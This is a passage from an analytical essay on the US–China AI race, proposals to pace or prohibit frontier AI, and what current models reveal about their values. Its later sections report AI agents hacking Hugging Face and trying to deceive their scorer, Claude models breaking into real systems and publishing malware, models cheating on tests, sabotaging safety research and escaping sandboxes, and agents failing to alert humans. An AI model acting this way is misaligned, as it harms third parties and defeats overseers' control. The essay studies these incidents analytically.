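If your rival is certain to race once you do, holding back is the better choice when the chance that it will follow your example is more than one in three. With the payoffs in the first column, that chance would have to be more than two in three. If your choice makes no difference, so that $p=q$, the condition can never be met. The numbers are only illustrative, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress, but they show why the case for American restraint depends so much on whether China would respond to it.

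The result would be different if a race might end in human extinction and extinction is worse than living under a rival's domination. The payoff when both sides race could then be below 0, and it might be better to hold back even if the rival was certain to race. But this assumes that one country racing alone is much less dangerous than two. If one reckless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, holding back would not prevent one.

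Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three risks of a race between the United States and China. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is war, because the two sides would find it hard to judge each other's strength. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles and aircraft, and a secret cyberattack might leave one side much weaker than it realised, so each could enter a war expecting to win. Fear of a sudden breakthrough might also make both quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the breakthrough was never going to happen. The third risk is that neither country wins, because people lose control of the AI.

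In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions how much a lead in AI would decide, since factories, energy supplies, minerals and alliances also determine who wins a war. If AI becomes so powerful that none of these matter, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it. This is a strong reply to the view that winning is safe because the winner will be a democracy.

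Neither paper finds that China is yet racing towards superintelligence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought nobody was fully racing, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many companies were giving their models away. If that is still true, a country that races now because it fears a rival may prompt that rival to start racing too.

### The case for slowing down together

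People who favour pacing want to keep most of the benefits of AI and use some extra time to make it safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for coming round to this view: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a large group of agents worked together on crimes nobody had asked them to commit. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test.

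Amodei thought proposals to pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

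Amodei partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who think extra time is useless if developers keep using the same methods. He says what developers would study, but he gives no strong evidence that a year or two would be enough.

If American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, they can't slow down by one or two years and stay ahead unless China slows down too or falls further behind. Amodei's plan to slow the race in the US depends partly on making China fall further behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models.

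Shared limits would also keep careful companies from falling behind, as a common rule does in Gan's model. OpenAI says it increasingly has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards.

A slowdown could fail if it covered only what companies release. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Outlook India reports that he expected research to continue while companies held back new abilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

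### The case for a prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, because they expect one built hastily to kill everyone. Someone less certain could reach the same conclusion, because nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe, and a serious mistake might be permanent. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for proof before allowing one. The video-maker Rob Miles thinks Anthropic is well placed to work on safety but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

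A treaty could also remove the main reason to race, the fear that somebody else will build AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if the risks are too high, countries could agree not to build AGI at all. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War despite being bitter rivals.

Such a treaty would need inspectors who could detect cheating, and penalties large enough to discourage it. A country that expects to gain $g$ by cheating, and to lose $L$ if caught, has reason to comply when $dL>g$, where $d$ is the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in four, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain. If a country believed that AGI would let it dominate the world, ordinary economic sanctions might not be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that there are few concrete proposals for stronger sanctions.

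Countries might enforce a ban by threatening each other directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which each country sabotages any rival project that comes too close to superintelligence. Countries would start with secret sabotage, then use open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. This needs less trust than a treaty, but every government has to understand the threat and believe it. A country might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly suspected a secret project there, and start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether the proposal would be more or less dangerous than an uncontrolled race.

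Any ban would also get harder to enforce over time. Governments can find enormous data centres, but better chips and methods will gradually let developers build the same AI with less equipment. A ban would probably delay superintelligence by years or decades rather than prevent it, so how people used that time would still matter.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe AI is possible. A pause that covered everyone would remove only the first reason. Thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want such a pause if it were indefinite. If he wouldn't, his remaining reasons are the benefits and his confidence that developers can make AI safe, and thezvi finds no explanation for that confidence. Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers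 couldn't make AI safe.

The two positions may be fairly close. A law that blocks each more powerful system until its developer shows that it has enough safeguards is a form of pacing if developers can usually pass the test within months, but a prohibition if nobody can pass it.

### What companies and governments have offered

In July 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* gave the idea its name, and Amodei links to it in his September essay. A letter can attract support, but it can't bind anyone who ignores it. His essays, and the responses to them, contain more definite offers:

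| Offer | What it promises or proposes | Who has to comply | Who checks | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Outsiders get access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own choice | The evaluators | None |
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and a board committee | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor for each company | None |
| OpenAI's principles | Limits on how far AI exceeds people, with safeguards at each stage | Nobody yet | Undecided | On capability, not directly on speed |
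| Amodei's proposed law | Tests, evaluators, waiting periods and capability thresholds | Developers of the most advanced AI, if Congress passes it | Government agencies and testers they license | Yes |
| US–China hotline | Reports of AI incidents | The two governments | No outside body | None |

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under an executive order issued the same day, the government must say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the Accord covers today's systems as well as any that are far more capable than humans.

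Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the Accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor checks again. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure staff fix any problems. But the Accord doesn't set a common testing method or a single auditor, so two companies could comply while using very different standards.

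Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage saying that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police themselves. The Accord could still help if auditors find dangerous faults early, but it gives no company a reason to go more slowly than its rivals.

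Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarizes some of them. A developer would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Because a company couldn't avoid the law by keeping its best system secret, the law would deal with much of the problem that Musk's version of pacing leaves open.

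Another part would limit how quickly AI can help to build better AI. Exame reports that Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model in research on its successors' abilities. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Even if a company could build each successor instantly, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to about 26. Anthropic's trial therefore tests whether the procedure works, but it would hardly slow anyone at the present rate of progress. Companies could also keep using their older models for research during the wait.

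The last part comes closest to Fudenberg and Koh's idea of pacing. WPXI reports that the government would block models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. The effect would depend on where Congress set the levels and what evidence it accepted. Thezvi worries that a reluctant company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being honest about the danger, but he supports Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

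In *People must remain in control of the future*, published after its September pause, OpenAI goes further than Amodei by calling for limits on how much more intelligent than people superintelligence becomes, even if developers align it perfectly. A system far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This concern is more about self-government than survival, and a benevolent AI wouldn't necessarily remove it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

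To set them, companies would need a common measure of how capable a system is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities it gave to the $N$ words that actually came next, then

$$\text{perplexity}=(p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

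Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies would have to use the same text and divide it into words the same way. A model that had memorised the text would look more intelligent than it was. Later training or tools can also make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI recommends using other tests alongside perplexity, and companies would probably have to rely heavily on them. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, although they could help competitors.

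OpenAI would want a company to show that people could still monitor its systems before it went past the first threshold, which has become harder to do as models have grown more capable. OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold should be or who would decide whether a company had met this requirement. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, though nobody outside OpenAI can yet hold it to that promise. It also says every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

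### Whether pacing would create a cartel

Critics of pacing argue that it would benefit the companies now in the lead. Il Foglio compares Amodei's plan to an old pattern in American politics, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for profit. Il Foglio argues that Amodei plays both parts. Anthropic has already accepted outside evaluators, so it would gain an advantage if the government required its competitors to bear the same expense. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies could easily afford to comply.

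David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation in 2025, calling Anthropic's warnings a strategy to capture its regulators. Albergotti, who reported the quarrel, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. They may believe their warnings and also profit from them. In Gan's model, a common rule is in the labs' own interest because it makes a catastrophe less likely, so a company can gain from a rule without the rule being bad. But rules could hurt smaller companies, and Congress could reduce that danger by applying the strictest requirements only to the most powerful systems.

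Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. But in a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take so long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the pace of politicians to that of Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

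The evaluators' independence is another difficulty. Hot Air and The American Conservative both claim that organisations Amodei favours have financial or family ties to Anthropic's leaders. The American Conservative also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, though it notes that METR claims to take no money from AI companies. Both outlets strongly oppose Amodei's plan, and their claims need checking. Still, a company that chooses and pays its own evaluators can replace any who are too strict. Amodei cites the supervisors who work alongside bank staff as a precedent, but those supervisors answer to a regulator. His proposed law could work the same way if the government chose the evaluators.

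Antitrust law may prevent companies from making the most useful agreements privately. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because this usually hurts customers, and a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look much the same. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

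They are probably right about much of what companies need to discuss. Rivals can share a method for detecting deception, or warn one another about a security flaw, without agreeing on how fast to work. An agreement on speed is a harder case. But a law limiting everyone's speed would avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective method.

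### Washington and Beijing

Trump has shown little interest in such a law. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question, and it ignores the possibility that the AI itself ends up in control. The Accord Trump signed two weeks later asked companies for more checks but let them develop AI as fast as they liked.

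China objected for nearly the opposite reason. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, protect American dominance and keep China out of decisions about how the world governs AI. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants to restrict China's chip supply while asking it to cooperate on safety. China would have little reason to slow down if that meant accepting permanent second place. The United States could offer something in return, such as easier access to chips under inspection, but this would shorten the lead Amodei wants to protect.

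The US and Chinese governments have made a modest start. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and further talks about AI. Amodei welcomed both. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, which Rendall and colleagues would count as a real gain. But neither government would learn from it how far the other's developers have got, and each would need to know that before it could safely agree to slow down.

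## What present models show about the values that hurried training produces

Whether a slowdown would help depends partly on how hard it is to give an AI good values. Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods would fail no matter how long a company used them. Christiano thinks ordinary training might well leave an AI with some care for people. Nobody can test either prediction on a superintelligence, but today's models are products of the kind of training they disagree about. By late 2026, researchers had learned a good deal about how those models behave.

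### How developers try to instil values

A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and so learns how both kind and cruel people talk. Developers then train it further to behave like a kind character.

Part of this work starts from written principles, such as the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have and asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude's own ethical judgement favours doing so. Human raters, or an AI applying the written principles, compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anthropic's *Alignment* says the company also builds practice environments and datasets for making Claude helpful, harmless and honest.

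Developers also train models with reinforcement learning on tasks. The model tries to solve a problem, and a program checks the result, usually without checking the method. Training then strengthens whatever led to a pass. If honest work passes with probability $h$ and some form of cheating passes with probability $c$, training favours cheating whenever $c>h$. On an impossible task $h$ is zero, so only cheating can earn a reward.

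Haste probably does the most damage here. Training requires many tasks with automatic checkers, and a developer that builds them quickly will leave more flaws in them and have less time to examine the finished model. Anthropic postponed its next model partly to raise its alignment standards before training began, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

### How a narrow lesson can spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems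 to have learned what sort of assistant would do this to a user, as well as how to write the code.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task just as well without getting worse elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its internal activity before the narrow training. This suggests that the training partly brings out tendencies the model already had.

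In November 2025, Anthropic studied a more realistic cause, reward hacking, which means passing a task's check without doing the task. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own as an agent.

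When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. As in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the effect depended on what the bad act implied about the model's character.

In both studies the researchers deliberately supplied the bad examples or the knowledge of how to cheat, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong. But the studies do show that a flaw in one part of training can affect a model's behavior in very different situations, which makes a rushed set of training tasks more dangerous than it looks.

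### Training a model to win

Competition can also shape a model's values directly, if its developer trains it to beat other models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users:

| Setting | Gain in success | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
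| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct rose even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative to each model's starting rate, so they can make a rare problem look common. If 1% of posts had contained disinformation before training, fewer than 3% would have contained it afterwards. Real audiences may also punish lies more than simulated ones do.

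Still, no developer in this experiment had to want a dishonest model. The audience rewarded persuasive claims, including some false ones. A company that sells 6% more with such a model has a reason to keep using it, and its competitors have a reason to copy it. This is good evidence that commercial pressure can make models less honest, but much weaker evidence about whether they would care if their customers lived or died.

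### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

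METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of why. Two METR staff and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. They looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, many of which had several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that would score them | 97 |
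| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had already worked out the hidden data using a forbidden method. They thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them for it, so they looked for ways to fool it. But METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, and that the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

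This looks like a small case of instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents sought access that might be useful later, though nobody had given them that goal. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that training on hard problems produces persistence, since about 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. But the agents showed no sign of seeking unlimited power. One of the main organisers seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found nothing there that would help with the test.

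Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One dismissed the doubt in its private reasoning with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what agents did. Among the exceptions, one agent refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher for private data, but checked with the other agents first and dropped the idea when one objected.

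Apart from the refusal, these agents held back only where restraint hardly affected their chances. Christiano's slightly kind AI would behave roughly this way, but so would a model that had learned some rules about hacking and followed them only when they didn't hinder it.

No agent alerted a human. Three to six of them considered doing so, and one that found exposed login details decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Yet the agents helped one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, including information they could never use themselves. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this. They were also mostly copies of one model, working on similar problems. Still, the pattern is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that AIs able to cooperate with each other will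 cooperate with people too. Anthropic has found something similar in experiments, where teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

The investigators acknowledge that they had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5% of the attackers, and didn't have time to check its list of motives carefully. Their agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate this after serious incidents. Without such an investigation, nobody can say how much hurried training contributed to the attack.

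### What Claude did when the simulation was real

Anthropic has looked harder for causes in its own models. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access.

In July, when the company had found only three of the cases, it treated them as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that everything around them was simulated. After more work, it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

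The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model's output was more likely to mention that its actions might do harm, but the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

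One way to interpret this is to ask how much an agent would have to care about the harm in order to stop. Let $p$ be the chance it gives to the systems being real, $H$ the weight it puts on harming them and $B$ the weight it puts on finishing the exercise. It should stop when

$$pH>B,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{B}{H}.$$

An agent that stops only when it is nearly certain the harm is real is acting as if harming strangers mattered little more than finishing a practice exercise. If it cared a hundred times more about avoiding the harm than about finishing the exercise, it would stop once it saw a 1% chance that the harm was real.

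Mythos 5 may instead have given the harm proper weight but talked itself into a low value of $p$. There is some evidence for this. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Measurements of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that it sometimes sounded surer than it was. If this is what happened, giving an AI the right concern for people may not be enough, because it can also learn to avoid noticing when that concern applies.

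Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it usually kept going when researchers reran the episode.

Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the tasks probably don't reward it directly. More alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

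None of the four cases involved a model hiding what it did or pursuing a goal of its own, so they are poor evidence of a secret desire to take over. They are better evidence that developers don't know their models well, since the company's checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases from October, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. These cases had little effect on anyone, but some involved US government sites.

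### The case that good values are easy to instil

A more hopeful view is that giving a model good values might take very little training. A model trained on most of what people have written has already learned in detail how a decent person behaves, so developers only have to get it to act on what it has learned. Emergent misalignment supports this view indirectly. A few thousand bad examples can make a model behave worse in general, so a similar number of good ones might improve its behavior just as broadly.

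In August 2026, Anthropic tested something close to this by asking Claude to work as an automated safety researcher and repair ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, flattery, privacy violations and reward hacking. For each failure, Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it, measured the result and started again. Anthropic graded Claude on the share of the gap it closed between the model's original score and a perfect score.

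Claude improved all ten, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, without reducing the general abilities the company measured. Its best methods also worked on safety tests it hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception it closed 85% of the gap on average, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favors Claude, because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. The best human proposal was also far better than the human average, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%.

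The most striking result came from a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of just over 2,000 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full training, used for the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%.

If training a model to behave well takes 60 hours and 2,000 examples, even a developer with a rival close behind can do it. The race would then matter much less than in Gan's model, which assumes that safety knowledge builds up over months and years. Yudkowsky and Soares would also have to explain why a problem they consider so hard is so easy to solve.

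They could reply that this isn't the problem they mean, since they already expect an AI to know what people mean by good behaviour, and a model can stop flattering its users without caring what happens to them. The experiment also depends on somebody having identified a failure and built a test for it, and nobody had built one for the mixture of real and simulated evidence that misled Mythos 5. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Christiano thought kindness was most likely to disappear.

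A monitoring model found that Claude had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research runs (2.4%), for example by fetching the test answers. The monitor caught these attempts because Claude's reasoning usually revealed them. A company in a hurry might read that reasoning less carefully, and later models might reveal less in it.

### How dangerous developers think their models are

Anthropic rates the risk that misalignment in its models will cause a catastrophe. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because the break-ins had made the company less certain. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low".

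These ratings depend on more than the models' values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A more capable future model could therefore deserve a worse rating even if its values were the same. The report also warns that a model's tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

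Anthropic had already faced a version of this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of that model's system card, quotes the company calling it the best-aligned model it had released and also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because if a model misbehaves a tenth as often as the last one but can do a hundred times as much damage when it does, the expected harm is ten times greater.

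A company has an interest in rating its own products as safe, so outside opinions help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from the newest model is low, though he complains that these assessments collect a lot of data and then come down to "vibes". His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that METR questioned the risk report's methods but accepted its conclusion. Low risk from today's models doesn't show which side is right about superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to come when an AI has far more options.

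### What models say they prefer

Another way to study an AI's values is to ask it to choose between options. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single consistent ranking could explain the choices that models make across many scenarios. No ranking fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and random answers would produce many such cycles. The study found fewer inconsistencies in more capable models, which suggests that their answers increasingly reflect something like a system of values and not just a mix of other people's opinions.

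A model could have consistent values and still rank human survival last, and *Utility Engineering* did find models that valued some AIs above some humans. If those rankings reflected what the models would actually do, they would be strong evidence against the hopeful view. They would also mean that developers who correct a model's outward behaviour may leave its underlying ranking unchanged, as the paper warns.

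But what a model says it prefers can be a poor guide to what it does. When Claude Fable 5 ran a business in a test, it found excuses for fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Conversely, a model that gives an ugly answer to an artificial question about whose life to save might never act on it. Studies of stated preferences are most useful for finding conflicts that researchers can then test by observing how models act.

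### Telling care from compliance

Claude's conduct has improved quickly on one measure. In a deliberately weakened test environment, researchers gave models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by going outside its permitted area. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used files or login details from outside:

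| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1 and is more capable, yet it behaved better, so greater capability doesn't have to bring worse conduct. But the two models were trained separately, so the table can't show how one model's values would change as it became more capable. Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and some of the improvement may be due to that suspicion.

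Good test results fit two quite different explanations. The model may care about the people its actions affect, or it may have learned to do what its supervisors reward. Suppose a caring model passes an ordinary test 99% of the time and a merely compliant one passes 98% of the time. After a hundred passes in a row, the odds in favour of care have risen by a factor of only

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{100}\approx2.8.$$

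Suppose researchers could convince the model that nobody was watching, that the people were real and that harming them would help it finish its task. If a caring model held back 95% of the time in this situation and a compliant one 50% of the time, restraint in all ten of ten tests would raise the odds that the model was caring rather than compliant by a factor of $(0.95/0.5)^{10}$, or about 600. The percentages are invented, and ten runs of one model aren't fully independent. But a few tests where the two explanations predict different behavior provide far more evidence than thousands where they don't.

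The most informative experiment would be to take a well-behaved model and train copies of it, for increasing lengths of time, on tasks where ignoring other people's interests helps. Researchers would then give each copy an apparently unwatched chance to gain by harming someone in a way that no rule mentions. If the model cares about people, it should keep giving up some reward to avoid the harm, even after long training. If it has only learned to comply, its restraint should fade, or last only where it expects somebody to check. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether care becomes more or less durable as ability grows.

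Tests using edited records of Mythos 5 have already examined how a model responds as harm becomes more likely to be real, and the result was bad. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues about permission, but respect for permission is closer to compliance than to care. Such respect would protect people only while the AI accepted their authority to refuse.

The experiment will also get harder to run. A model may behave well because it detects signs of a test, so researchers would need to know how it interprets its situation as well as what it does. They can look for those interpretations in its written reasoning, but a model doesn't always write down what influences its behavior, and measurements of its internal activity still give only weak evidence. Reviewing real use partly avoids this problem, but ordinary users rarely give a model a tempting and unwatched chance to do serious harm.

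A favourable result would make Christiano's view considerably more likely, but it wouldn't prove that a superintelligence would spare people, since no present model has a real chance to take over the world. If restraint faded under further training, that would support the objection Christiano found most convincing and be a strong reason not to build more capable agents with the same methods. Getting either result would take months of work on a model that its developer could otherwise be selling.

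## Developers with unusual aims

A company that learned how to give an AI real concern for people could probably use the same methods to give it some other goal. Everyone else's fate would then depend on what the winning developer wanted. That developer might welcome the replacement of humanity, or want power for a small group. It might also give the AI a single ideal, such as seeking truth, and expect care for people to follow.

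### Developers who would accept replacement

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that AIs, or people augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. Nobody governs the whole world, and people don't agree on how to run it. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

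The argument would fail if countries agreed on a limit and enforced it, so it depends on pessimism about treaties. The last step is also doubtful in general, because the cleverest people don't usually rule everyone else. It is more plausible for a superintelligence, which might be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. But even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good, just as the inevitability of death doesn't make most people want to die sooner.

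Sutton has other reasons for welcoming it. He sees the arrival of designed minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of their part in it. In *The future of AI*, he says they should embrace it with courage and a sense of adventure. NUS News, a university publication in Singapore, quotes him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good". He has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* That might be a reason to give AIs freedom or property, but not for people to give up their own.

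Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because we would worry about handing power to the next generation of humans if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over the world anyway, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat their children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not trying to plan their whole lives.

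Sutton doubted that everyone shares any universal values, but conceded that change should be voluntary. A developer that built humanity's successor without asking would impose it on billions of people, so Sutton's argument, like Shiller's philosophical one, does not support such a developer.

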